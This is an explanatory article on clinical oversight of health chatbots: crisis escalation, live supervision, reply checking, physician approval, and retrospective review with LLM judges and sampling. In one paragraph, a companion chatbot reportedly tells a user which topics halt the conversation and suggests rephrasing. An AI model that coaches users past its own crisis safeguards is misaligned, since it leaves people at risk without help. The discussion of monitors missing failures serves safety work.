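Dartmouth researchers built Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and tested it with a team ready to contact users. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes the trial, which enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The 106 who used Therabot received daily prompts for four weeks and could keep using it for four more. The rest were on a waiting list.

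Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a safety procedure that combined signposting with escalation. When a detector found signs of a crisis, a flashing button offered direct connections to emergency services, a suicide line and a text line. At the same time, the care team was alerted, and a member called or texted the user to assess the risk and arrange further care if necessary.

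Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from Therabot, such as medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so there was roughly one safety intervention for every 1,800 messages. At the same rate per person, a service with 10,000 similar patients would need about 25 safety interventions a day.

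Escalation can't wait for office hours. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) notes that people sometimes used Therabot more in the middle of the night. It quotes Michael Heinz, who led the study, as saying a team has to be able to intervene "possibly right away".

The published counts don't show how many patients the 15 interventions involved, how quickly staff reached them, how many answered or what care they then received. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (2026) reports that the trial noted no adverse events. This is reassuring, but with only 15 interventions and no comparison, nobody can tell how many of those patients would have been safe without them.

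Smaller pilots have tested even less of the sequence. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a therapy chatbot that flagged any mention of self-harm or abuse for immediate human follow-up, but no alert occurred. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026), 8% of participants triggered at least one alert. A clinician promptly reviewed every alert, and none was serious enough to require a phone call. The pilot had excluded people at higher risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts.

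A clinic can't tell from such results whether its nurse would answer the phone at 23:40. It could find out by sending test alerts at night and at weekends, as hospitals run fire drills.

### Transfers from a voice agent

A chatbot that talks to patients by phone can pass them to a person during the call. The largest published evaluation comes from Hippocratic AI, a company that supplies such voice agents to health services. *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025) describes this evaluation, which covered 307,038 calls. Bhimani co-founded the company and is its chief medical officer.

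Hippocratic AI says it hired 6,234 US clinicians, mostly nurses, to play patients in "test calls", although the paper's title suggests the patients were real. The clinicians flagged anything that seemed unsafe. The company's nurses then checked each flag and judged its severity, and physicians decided the difficult cases. Over four versions of the system, the rate of correct advice rose from about 80% to 99.38%. The rate of advice that could cause severe harm was 0.10% in the third version and 0.00% in the fourth.

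This three-tier review escalates the voice agent's mistakes to more senior reviewers, rather than escalating patients. The test callers are only playing patients, and they know which symptoms matter. A nurse playing Ruth would probably mention both possible signs of a blood clot, in her calf and her breathing, whereas Ruth might leave one out. The results are good evidence that the agent's advice improved in testing, but they don't show whether patients in danger reached a clinician. Bhimani nevertheless credits the method with letting more than 95% of patient calls run on "auto-pilot".

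*Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), from the same company, reports escalation rates for live calls. In these rates, a call counts as escalated if it needs an immediate transfer to a human or a review within 24 hours.

| Per 10,000 connected calls | June 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All escalations | 340 | 77 |
| Immediate transfers | 122 | 26 |

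The company attributes the drop to a newer version whose specialised models ask better follow-up questions and so raise fewer false alarms. That may be right, but the rate would also fall if the agents missed more dangers or made more routine calls. Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the error rate for escalation decisions fell from 0.32% to 0.07%, and that the latest errors caused no harm. If the 0.07% is a share of all calls, there was about one error for every 11 escalations. They don't say how many of those errors were missed dangers, how many transferred patients reached a human, or what happened to those patients.

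### Whether the chatbot should keep talking

After raising an alert, a chatbot can stop, keep talking, or pause its routine questions and deal only with the danger.

Stopping the conversation prevents the chatbot from giving a harmful reply and may prompt the patient to phone for help. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) describes jAImes, a German information chatbot that has instructions to direct users to emergency services in a crisis and give no further advice. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* mentions another app, Clare R, that blocks further use.

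However, stopping the conversation leaves the patient alone, and they may learn which words to avoid. When Hepburn asked a chatbot on Character.AI, a companion app, about its safeguards, it listed topics that would halt the conversation and recommended phrasing things differently. A chatbot's description of its own safeguards may be wrong, but users can also find out by trial and error which words halt the conversation.

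Therabot kept responding even when a user ignored the button and refused the care team's calls. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior researcher, told Hepburn that he would rather people kept using something they were already willing to use, because shutting it down could have serious consequences. This argument is strong in Daniel's case because the chat may be the only contact he accepts, and continuing it gives the nurse time to reach him.

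The argument is much weaker for Ruth, because she could be calling an ambulance instead of typing. Her chatbot should pause the questions about her knee, ask whether she has called an ambulance and whether anyone is with her, and repeat the instruction if she hasn't called. It can resume the routine questions when a clinician allows it.

Pausing is the best default. If a patient is suicidal, the chatbot should turn the conversation to safety rather than end it, and the nurse should be able to read what is said. The chatbot should stop once a human has taken over or if it is making things worse, for instance by agreeing with a delusion. Someone should contact the patient before it stops, as the MindfulDiary team did before suspending its app for three days. None of these studies compared the three options, so the choice rests on clinical judgement.

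### What patients want

People who use chatbots for mental health support generally want a human in a crisis. In *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 adults in the UK with conditions such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, all of whom used general-purpose chatbots. Nine said a chatbot was no longer enough in a crisis. One woman said that if she were actively suicidal, she would need to phone her GP. Another said she wouldn't use AI if she felt "very heavy and despairing".

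Participants wanted stronger safeguards, including clear routes to human help, and opposed a ban on using chatbots for mental health. One woman told ChatGPT she felt very low and found it very helpful when it told her to call her GP. This advice was enough for her because she could still act on it. Another participant pointed out that a suicidal person may lack the insight to accept help. She also liked the idea of a chatbot sharing her thoughts with her therapist, because the therapist would know sooner how she felt. One man suggested that a care provider could recommend the chatbot and review the conversations.

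These interviews support escalation as well as signposting, since people who intend to phone a human in a crisis may be unable to when it comes. They are weaker evidence about how escalation should work, because most participants were imagining a crisis and the study excluded people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, who may have had more experience of treatment against their will. People who want their therapist to know more also may not want an unexpected call at midnight.

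### Hard cases

Ruth might take back what she wrote, for example by adding at 23:42 that she is just unfit and the chatbot should forget it. She may be right, or she may be afraid of going back to hospital, and the chatbot can't tell which. It should send the retraction to the doctor but keep the alert open. Only a clinician should close an alert at the top urgency level, and a short phone call may be enough. The same applies to Daniel if he says he was joking about the tablets. Therabot's detector sometimes reacted to people who thought about death but had no intention of acting on it, and a person who asks a few questions can usually tell the difference better than a rule can. For a minor flag, such as redness around a wound, a clear correction can reasonably lower the urgency.

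The doctor may not know where to send the ambulance if, for example, Ruth is recovering at her sister's flat and the hospital has only her home address. The chatbot should ask where she is straight after telling her to call an ambulance, and it could confirm her address at the start of each session during the riskiest weeks. An anonymous service can't do this. The jAImes team couldn't contact a user who had expressed explicit suicidal thoughts without triggering the emergency response. Lange and colleagues reconsidered the service's anonymity but kept it, partly because people disclose stigmatised problems more readily when they are anonymous. That choice is defensible for an information service, but a clinic that promises to follow up when patients are in danger has to know who they are.

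When the user is a minor, it is difficult to decide whom to inform. A 15-year-old may tell a chatbot about self-harm because she doesn't want her parents to know. A parent could lock away the tablets or take her to hospital, but may also be the person hurting her. The alert should therefore go to a clinician, who decides when to involve the family. A physical emergency like Ruth's is different because any adult in the house can help at once. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2019) describes a trial in which human therapists treated depressed adolescents online. The researchers collected each participant's address and identity number and explained beforehand that they would break confidentiality in an imminent crisis. This warning is fair, though some teenagers will then disclose less.

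Daniel might write that nobody is to phone him. He may still be willing to exchange messages, so the nurse should offer that first. His refusal doesn't end the escalation, because the nurse already knows about the tablets and can consult his psychiatrist. She then has to decide whether to send someone against his wishes, which depends on how immediate the danger is and what the law allows. While she decides, the chatbot should stay in contact with him and tell him that she has seen what he wrote.

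Patients who hide their symptoms to avoid escalation are the hardest to help. Suppose Ana reported shivering after an earlier round of chemotherapy, spent seven hours in the emergency department and turned out to have no infection. This time she is shivering again but types that she feels fine. Her message doesn't trigger an alert, so none of the later escalation steps happen.

Escalation may also discourage the openness that makes chatbots useful. One man told Purohit and Heuer that he had withheld information from his therapist but felt freer with ChatGPT because it wouldn't judge him. He might be less open with a chatbot that reported to his therapist.

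A clinic can give patients less reason to hide things by explaining in advance which answers lead to a call and which to an ambulance, and by starting with the mildest response that is safe. After a false alarm, a nurse could ask Ana how the night had affected her and what would make her willing to report a fever again. The clinic could also phone patients whose answers suddenly become normal after an escalation, although some of them will be well.

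## Clinicians who supervise the conversation or approve the advice

Escalation starts with a flag, so it can't help a patient if the software hasn't detected the danger. A clinic can rely less on flags by having a clinician read the conversation. An oncology nurse who read Ana's message about shivering would be alarmed even if nobody had written a rule about it, and she would also notice if the chatbot's reply was wrong. She can prevent more harm if she reads the conversation sooner.

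### Three points at which a clinician can step in

Suppose the chatbot tells Ana to get some rest. Under live supervision, a nurse watches the chat and sees this reply when Ana does. The nurse can't take it back, but within seconds she can stop the chatbot and ask Ana for her temperature.

If the clinic checks replies after the chatbot sends them, the nurse might open this one ten minutes later. She can still withdraw it and phone Ana, but Ana may have gone to bed by then.

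If a clinician must approve the chatbot's advice before it is released, Ana never sees the advice to rest. The chatbot only asks her questions, then drafts its advice for the clinician to sign. But she also gets no other advice until the clinician opens her file.

| Arrangement | What the clinician sees | When | What the clinician can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | Every message from both sides | As it appears | The next bad reply, and most of what the patient might do because of the last one |
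| Checking sent replies | Each of the chatbot's replies | Minutes after the patient | The patient following bad advice for long |
| Approval before release | The transcript, a draft note and a draft message to the patient | After the interview | The patient seeing a wrong diagnosis or plan at all |

A clinic can combine these approaches. It can also have clinicians approve every message, as they did in the MindfulDiary pilot with five patients, but then the patient has to wait for a clinician each time.

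### Live supervision at a Boston clinic

A doctor watched every conversation when Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE was first used with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* describes the trial, which ran from April to November 2025 at a large primary-care practice in Boston. One hundred adults with an urgent-care appointment chatted by text with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and then told them which diagnoses were possible, so a patient could have had a wrong idea of their diagnosis for days before seeing a clinician.

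Seven internal medicine physicians shared the supervision. The patient shared their screen over a video call, and the physician watched with camera and microphone off. The physicians had instructions to interrupt the chat for any of four reasons:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress caused by the conversation with AMIE
- potential for clinical harm, in the physician's judgement
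- a request from the patient to end the session

When the chat ended, the physician came back on the call to answer questions and correct any errors. After the first ten patients, the team stopped recruiting until staff had read all the transcripts and other data. They found no reason to change the procedure.

The physicians never stopped a chat. Three times they made a remark to the patient, during the chat or at the end. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and the patient did not have one. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

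Two of the three remarks therefore concerned emergencies, where a gap matters most. A stricter physician might have stopped the chat to rule out the possible emergency, since "potential for clinical harm" is a broad criterion. Physicians also had a good reason to let smaller errors pass, because they could correct them in the conversation a few minutes later. The number of stops measures how often a physician thought it necessary to end a chat, and AMIE could make many mistakes without a physician doing so.

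These conversations were also unlikely to need stopping, because clinic staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint was about mental health. No patient was sent to emergency care, so the trial couldn't show whether AMIE handles a real emergency safely. Even without these exclusions, 100 conversations would be too few to rule out a danger that arises in one conversation in 50.

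Screening at booking didn't always work. In two further chats, the patient wanted to talk about something other than the complaint in their record, and the study excluded that topic (pregnancy in one case, mental health in the other). Both patients left the study and aren't among the 100. A clinic that limits its chatbot to simple complaints should expect the same, and needs to decide in advance who takes over when a patient raises something else.

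Supervision may also have changed the conversations. The patients knew a doctor was watching, which probably made them less likely to argue with AMIE or confront it with things they had read online. Such challenges can make an LLM's answers worse. The doctor's presence may have reassured patients too, so the results don't show how calm they would be if they received a list of possible diagnoses with no doctor present.

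Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer to share their screen, which excluded some people, and about 7% of those enrolled couldn't finish because of device problems. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent-care visits in this period, but only 39% of participants were 50 or older. Older patients also took longer to chat, partly because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines. Live supervision was therefore hardest to provide for older patients, who often have the most complicated histories.

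After 50 chats, AMIE's replies had become slow, so the team switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team expected little loss of quality, but each model's record without stops covers only about 50 chats.

### The journal version and the unread transcripts

The Lancet has since published the study, as Schaekermann (2026) announced on Google's blog in October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that in the published version supervisors still never stopped a chat for safety reasons, but they corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. The 98 are the patients who also attended their appointment.

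Six is twice the number of remarks in the preprint. The journal version may use a wider definition, for example by including small additions after the chat, but a news report is weak evidence for the exact count. Yesil (2026), in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*, describes the additions as frequent but gives no number. At six in 98, a supervisor would have something to add in about one chat in 16. That is rare enough for AMIE to look competent, but if a clinic ran 100 such chats a day without supervision, about six patients a day would leave with something uncorrected.

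The study also shows that a second reader can be unreliable. Staff sent AMIE's transcript and summary to the clinician who was going to see the patient. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read either document before the appointment. They returned no survey for the other 38 patients, so the surveys confirm that a clinician read the material for only 44 of 98.

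Much of the problem was practical. AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. Some clinicians also disliked receiving it outside the time they set aside to prepare for visits, because they had to look at the same patient twice. Connecting AMIE to the record system would probably help. In the 44 visits where clinicians had read the material, they found it helpful in 33 and somewhat harmful in one.

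This put patients in Boston at little risk because a supervisor had already watched the chat. A clinic that dropped the supervisors and relied on the treating clinician would have had no check before at least 16 visits. Those patients would still have seen a doctor, but the doctor wouldn't have known what the chatbot had told them.

### Checking each reply within 15 minutes

The French health insurer Alan used a less demanding arrangement for its chatbot, Mo. Alan's members can write to a doctor through its app, and in 2024 the company began offering them a conversation with Mo first. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes how general practitioners (GPs) supervised Mo.

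Each conversation had an assigned GP, who had to rate every message from Mo within 15 minutes by choosing one of four icons. If the GP chose the icon that hid a message, the patient saw only that a message had been hidden, and the GP had to take over the conversation. The GP could also stop Mo at any time, after which it never resumed, or contact the patient directly if the matter was urgent. At the end, the GP read the whole conversation and wrote to the patient to confirm or correct the advice.

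Mo worked from 9:00 to 23:00, while the doctors' chat was open from 7:00 to midnight, so doctors were always on duty to check Mo's messages. If Ruth had written to this service at 23:40, she would have reached a doctor directly. Mo was also switched off for psychological emergencies.

Alan introduced Mo in stages over four months. Its own employees tried it first, then a small share of members supervised by specially trained GPs, and finally half the members supervised by all the GPs. Lizée and colleagues then ran a three-week randomised experiment covering 926 cases in September and October 2024. They offered half of the patients a conversation with Mo, and 81% of those who answered the offer accepted.

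Mo completed 298 conversations. GPs rated 95% of them good or excellent and none dangerous overall. If they rated all 298, they rated about 15 below good. Patients offered Mo were slightly more satisfied than patients who had only a doctor (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5). They also found the information slightly clearer and trusted it about as much.

These results are encouraging, but the safety rating has some weaknesses. The GP who supervised each conversation also rated it, and worked for the service that was introducing Mo. No independent doctor rated the conversations without knowing who had written the replies. GPs also scored the advice, the questions and the accuracy separately from their overall impression, so a GP could mark an essential question as missing and still call the whole conversation merely "laborious", especially after correcting the problem themselves. Five of the six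 authors worked at Alan.

The experiment also can't separate Mo's safety from the doctors' work. Patients received Mo's advice together with a GP's confirmation, so their satisfaction was with both. This is the right way to run such a service, but the experiment provides little evidence of how Mo would perform if a GP checked its advice later or not at all.

A 15-minute limit for GP review can be longer than the whole conversation. Patients who used the history-taking chatbot PreA spent only about three and a half minutes on it, so under this limit they could have left before a GP had to look at the first reply. Many GPs may have been much quicker than the limit required. But a patient who types fast can be several messages ahead of the reviewer, and one bad early reply can misdirect the rest of the conversation.

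Whether the delay matters depends on what the bad reply tells the patient to do. If the chatbot tells Ana to rest, a phone call 14 minutes later undoes most of the damage, because she has lost only 14 minutes. But a patient told to take a second dose of a heart medicine may have swallowed it before the GP hides the message. Checking replies soon after they are sent therefore works well against false reassurance but poorly against instructions that patients can follow at once. A clinic could let the chatbot send ordinary questions and general information immediately, but hold any message that mentions a dose until a clinician has read it.

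### An interview without advice

Google's researchers took this idea further in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Their version of AMIE, called guardrailed-AMIE or g-AMIE, interviews the patient but gives no individual advice. A physician later decides what to tell the patient. The physician doesn't have to be present during the interview, so this arrangement is much easier to staff than live supervision.

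The rule depends on the definition of individual medical advice, which is either a specific diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation fitted to that patient, such as a treatment, a test, a referral or a change in lifestyle. For example, telling a patient that her headaches sound like migraine is a diagnosis, while telling her that headaches have many causes is general information.

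g-AMIE has three parts, all built on the LLM Gemini 2.0 Flash. The dialogue agent takes the history, forms a list of possible diagnoses that it keeps to itself, and asks further questions to tell them apart. It then summarises what the patient has said, asks for corrections and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

The guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. Telling the LLM not to give individual advice isn't enough, because worried patients ask what is wrong with them and an LLM trained to be helpful tends to answer. If the guardrail agent finds individual advice in a draft reply, it rewrites the reply, up to three times. The limit keeps the patient from waiting too long, but some advice may still get through.

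After the interview, a third agent writes a note in the standard format American doctors use, covering what the patient reported, any measurements or findings, the likely diagnoses and a plan. The agent also drafts a message to the patient with the diagnosis and next steps.

The physician sees all of this on one screen, with the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. She can edit the note and the message, then either sign the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Ten physicians helped design the screen, and they wanted the transcript there so they could check the note against it. If the note records "no fever" but nobody asked about fever, the physician can discover the error by reading the transcript.

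### The 60-scenario test

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE with actors who played patients in 60 written scenarios. Half of the scenarios involved conditions that British guidance expects a physician associate to handle alone, and the rest involved harder ones. In each scenario, the same actor also played the patient for a doctor with little experience and for a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who, like g-AMIE, were not allowed to give advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interview, and other physicians judged the results.

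| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Messages to patients accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Scenarios in which edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

g-AMIE gave advice in six of the 60 interviews despite the guardrail agent, usually only once. This is about as good as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants managed. The doctors did worse, probably because they are used to telling patients what they think. The comparison is somewhat unfair to all the clinicians, since none of them normally works this way, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the test likely underestimates what clinicians can do.

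Each scenario came with ten danger signs that an interviewer should ask about. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, while the two groups of clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%. Missed signs matter more when advice depends on a later review, because the physician can't question the patient while reading the file. She has to notice the omission and arrange a follow-up. The judges thought g-AMIE had collected too little information for a decision in only 6.7% of scenarios, which suggests that many of the missed signs wouldn't have changed the outcome. However, the scenarios were written for an examination, and omitting a question is most dangerous when the patient's answer would have been unexpected.

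Reviewing a g-AMIE interview took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a full consultation by text. The figure for the full consultation comes from an earlier study with a similar design, so the comparison is rough. Doctors also type more slowly than they talk, so a clinic that sees patients in person may save less time. A careful review could take longer than the visit itself where consultations last under five minutes, as they did in the hospitals that tried PreA.

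### What the physicians changed

The physicians accepted the message to the patient in 56 of the 60 g-AMIE scenarios (93.3%), but the judges approved of the final decision in only half of the scenarios. In most of the others, they thought the physician hadn't edited the note properly. They approved of even fewer decisions based on the clinicians' interviews (40.0% and 28.3%). A physician's approval shows that they were willing to take responsibility for the message, which is valuable, but it doesn't show that the message was right or safe.

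The physician's edits sometimes made the list of possible diagnoses worse. The judges rated the list before and after editing. For g-AMIE, the edits improved the list in four scenarios, made no difference in 43 and lowered its quality in 13 (21.7%). Editing improved the human clinicians' notes more, probably because they were weaker to begin with. g-AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% and 53.3% for the two groups of human clinicians.

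g-AMIE wrote long notes, and physicians often shortened them, for example by deleting the reasons for the diagnoses. Some of the 13 lower ratings may reflect less detailed notes rather than worse decisions about the patient. Editing harmed the plans less than the diagnoses. Physicians also made edits that clearly improved safety, such as removing made-up statements, which they did about as often in the clinicians' notes as in g-AMIE's.

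One common change was to add that the patient needed more urgent or more intensive care. Vedadi and colleagues show a g-AMIE note that didn't mention that the patient might need to be admitted to hospital. A physician who notices such an omission may save the patient's life, which is the best argument for having someone with clinical experience approve the advice.

A clinic that uses this arrangement shouldn't drop approval because of the 13 scenarios. It could keep the chatbot's original list next to the edited one and ask the physician for a short reason when she deletes a serious diagnosis. If a patient later turns out to have had a disease that wasn't on the edited list, the clinic can see whether the chatbot missed it or the physician removed it.

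### What withholding advice prevents

Withholding advice until someone with medical training has read it works well against the dangers that Draelos and colleagues found in public chatbots, such as the suggestion of salty broth for a patient who might be a baby. It also protects patients from frightening wrong diagnoses. For example, a man with a tension headache won't worry that he has a brain tumour because an LLM listed it as the third possible cause.

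g-AMIE is better at keeping wrong diagnoses from patients than live supervision, which lets the patient read everything the chatbot writes. AMIE's patients in Boston saw its possible diagnoses immediately, and the supervisor could only comment afterwards. With g-AMIE, a wrong diagnosis reaches the patient only if the guardrail agent misses it or the physician approves it.

Questions can still cause some of the same harm as advice. If a chatbot asks a woman with stomach pain whether anyone in her family has had bowel cancer, she may infer that cancer is a possibility and worry until the physician replies. If it asks Ana ten questions about her sleep and then thanks her, she may conclude that the shivering isn't important. Neither conversation contains a diagnosis or a recommendation, so a guardrail agent would allow both. The clinic therefore has to test the questions as carefully as the advice.

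Requiring approval before release also delays answers for patients with minor problems. A chatbot could correctly tell someone within a minute that they have a cold, but the patient has to wait for a physician to approve the answer. Some will ask a general-purpose chatbot in the meantime, which will answer without supervision. A clinic could reduce this by sending general information that its clinicians have already checked, such as a leaflet on colds, with a clear statement that it isn't a diagnosis.

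### Patients who need care before the physician opens the file

Suppose Ruth's hospital had used a chatbot like g-AMIE on the night of her blood clot. The chatbot asks about her calf and her breathing, and she answers every question. At 23:55 it tells her that a physician will receive the conversation. Its draft note lists a blood clot in the lung as the most likely diagnosis and recommends emergency care. Ruth may have died by the time a physician opens the file at 08:20, agrees with the note and phones her.

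The wait caused all of the harm in this example. The chatbot asked good questions, the note was correct and the physician made no mistake. Ruth might have been safer without the chatbot, because she might have phoned someone at 23:40 if she hadn't believed a physician was about to read her answers.

The 60-scenario test couldn't detect harm caused by waiting for a physician's review. Its patients were actors, who don't get worse while a file waits, so a correct message scored the same however late a real patient would have received it. But physicians often had to add that a patient needed more urgent care. That is a reason to worry about delay, because a real patient would have gone without that instruction until the review.

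Even the rule against advice can block help in an emergency. "Call an ambulance now" is a recommendation fitted to Ruth's symptoms, so it counts as advice under Vedadi and colleagues' definition, which has no exception for emergencies. A guardrail agent that applied the definition literally would remove the sentence that could save her. An LLM may well let the sentence through, but a clinic shouldn't rely on that.

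The simplest solution is for clinicians to approve the emergency advice before any conversation starts. Ruth's surgical team already writes the rule that triggers an alert, so it can also write the message that the software sends word for word. The guardrail agent has instructions to let these messages through. A clinician has still approved everything Ruth reads, but months in advance. The team can't foresee every emergency, so the chatbot also needs a general message for anything else that looks dangerous, and a way to alert the on-call staff at the same time.

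Some projects rely on patients to seek help themselves in an emergency. *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* describes a planned trial of a health education chatbot for people who have had a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. The chatbot can't yet alert the clinical team automatically. Staff will read the logs once a day and refer patients to the team if necessary. The researchers will train patients beforehand not to rely on the chatbot for chest pain, severe breathlessness, fainting or thoughts of suicide, and to contact their doctor, an emergency department or the emergency line instead.

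This is honest, and for an education service it may be enough. But if a patient reports chest tightness just after staff have read the day's logs, nearly 24 hours could pass before anyone sees the message. The training helps only if he recognises the tightness as the chest pain he was warned about, and people often ask a chatbot because they aren't sure whether a symptom is serious.

The clinic still has to limit the wait for patients who can safely wait. The software can use the chatbot's draft diagnosis to sort the files so that a physician opens the most urgent first, and it should do so as soon as each interview ends. A list in order of arrival would put Ana behind 30 people with colds. The chatbot's last message should give a time, such as "A doctor will reply by noon tomorrow", and name the symptoms that mean the patient should phone sooner. If nobody has opened the file by the promised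 time, the software should alert someone.

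## Reviewing conversations afterwards

Retrospective review, or reading transcripts after the conversations have ended, can reveal errors that a chatbot repeats across patients. A physician who approves the chatbot's advice sees only one patient's file at a time. She may catch the false "no fever" in Ana's note, but she can't tell that the chatbot wrote "no fever" in dozens of other notes this month without having asked about fever. The review comes too late to change the chatbot's replies, but often soon enough to phone the patient.

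### What review is for

A clinic can review conversations to find patients who still need help, to measure how often the chatbot fails, or to correct the chatbot. Each purpose requires different transcripts and a different speed of review.

If the chatbot wrongly tells Ana at eight in the evening to rest and nobody notices at the time, a nurse who reads the conversation at midnight can still phone her. To help patients in Ana's position, a clinic has to check every conversation within hours, at least with software, and staff should read the most worrying ones first. The nurse can stop reading as soon as she knows that Ana needs a call, without working out why the chatbot failed.

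Measuring the failure rate can take a month, but reviewers must choose the transcripts fairly. They must include conversations that nobody suspected of failure, and apply one definition of failure to all of them. Ideally they don't know which conversations the software flagged, because a flag could sway their judgement. Stamatis and colleagues hid the flags from the clinicians who read their random sample of 600 conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash.

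A developer who wants to correct the chatbot needs many examples of the same mistake. Twenty conversations in which it asked about sleep instead of fever are more useful to her than a representative sample of 600 conversations that includes only one with that mistake. She also needs some conversations in which it did ask about fever, to see what was different.

| Purpose | Which transcripts | How soon |
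|---|---|---|
| Find patients who need help | All of them: software checks each one and staff read the most worrying | Within hours |
| Measure the failure rate | A random sample that includes unflagged conversations | Within weeks |
| Correct the chatbot | Many examples of one failure, plus similar conversations that went well | Before the next version |

The purposes can overlap in a single transcript. If a reviewer who is only counting failures finds that Daniel wrote about saving up tablets and nobody phoned him, she has to raise the alarm at once.

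### Which transcripts to read

Reading every conversation is the simplest method, and it suits a pilot or a very small service. GPs at the insurer Alan read all conversations with its chatbot Mo. Busier services usually have software flag suspicious conversations, and clinicians read only those.

Clinicians who review only flagged conversations can't tell how many failures the software missed. Suppose a hospital's chatbot holds 10,000 conversations a month and mishandles 100 of them. An LLM judge flags 500 conversations, including 60 of the 100. Clinicians who read the flagged conversations find those 60 failures but not the other 40. Then the hospital switches to a cheaper judge, which flags 300 conversations, including 30 failures. The monthly report now shows half as many failures, although the chatbot still mishandles 100 conversations a month.

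Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if doctors give the definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive, the first test's sensitivity will look too high, because nobody finds the ill patients it missed. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* recommends also checking a random sample of the negatives, large enough to find some misses. Its example is a heart disease study in which fewer than 2% of patients with a negative first test (97 of 6,745) had their result verified. Checking more of them would have meant unnecessary procedures for healthy people. A chatbot service can check negatives much more easily, because reading a transcript causes no physical harm, though the patient loses some privacy.

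A simple random sample gives every conversation the same chance of selection, so it yields an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate, but it contains few failures. If the hospital's clinicians read 200 of the 10,000 conversations, they should expect to find about two of the 100 that went wrong. Stamatis and colleagues had the same difficulty with 600 conversations, of which six contained suicidal or self-harm content. Their LLM judge had flagged all six, but six cases are so few that its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

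In stratified sampling, the clinic divides the conversations into groups and samples each group separately. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which concerns tests of AI agents rather than patients, describes sampling 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test where possible. This gives human readers more failures to examine than a simple random sample would. The researchers still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed failures, and their estimates of sensitivity remained imprecise.

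The hospital has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose its clinicians read 100 of the 500 flagged conversations and find 12 failures, then read 500 of the 9,500 unflagged ones and find two. Scaled up, that makes 60 failures among the flagged conversations and 38 among the unflagged, so the failure rate is about 1% and the judge's sensitivity is about 61%. Dividing the 14 failures by the 600 transcripts read would give 2.3%, which is too high because flagged conversations are over-represented. The sensitivity estimate also changes a lot with small differences in the unflagged sample. It would be 76% if the clinicians had found one failure there, and 51% if they had found three.

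Besides dividing conversations by flag, a clinic could review extra transcripts from patients who stopped answering halfway, wrote in a second language or had surgery within the past month. Failures may be more common in these groups, and a simple random sample might include hardly any of their conversations.

### The jAImes study

The fullest published example of retrospective review is Lange and colleagues' September 2026 study of jAImes, the anonymous German chatbot that answers questions about Parkinson's disease. They covered all 2,035 conversations from the first 129 days after the public launch, 11 November 2025 to 20 March 2026. Counting each user entry and the chatbot's reply together as one message, the median conversation was two messages long, and 42% of conversations consisted of a single message.

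One LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5, talks to the user. A second, Mistral Small 3.2, looks for answers in 221 selected documents and has instructions to use nothing else. The chatbot is not allowed to diagnose, suggest doses or change anyone's treatment. Clinicians and a user group tested it informally for about six months before the launch, which included trying to trick it, but the team did no formal safety study.

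The CARE-LLM review procedure has four parts: an LLM judge rates every conversation, experts read the flagged ones, experts also read a random sample of those rated good, and the team uses confirmed failures to change the chatbot. The judge, Mistral Medium, ran once, after the 129 days ended. It rated each conversation as good, partially adequate or inadequate, and separately indicated whether a human should read it and why.

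The judge rated 1,803 conversations (88.6%) good, 224 partially adequate and eight inadequate. Most of the partial ratings reflected missing information, such as the address of a local self-help group, rather than unsafe answers. The conversations then passed through several stages:

| Stage | Conversations |
|---|---|
| All conversations | 2,035 |
| Flagged by the judge for human review | 212 |
| Negative or mixed feedback from the user | 28, of which 16 were also flagged |
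| Read by the first reviewer | 224 |
| Sent to two neurologists | 45 |
| Confirmed as critical | 5 |

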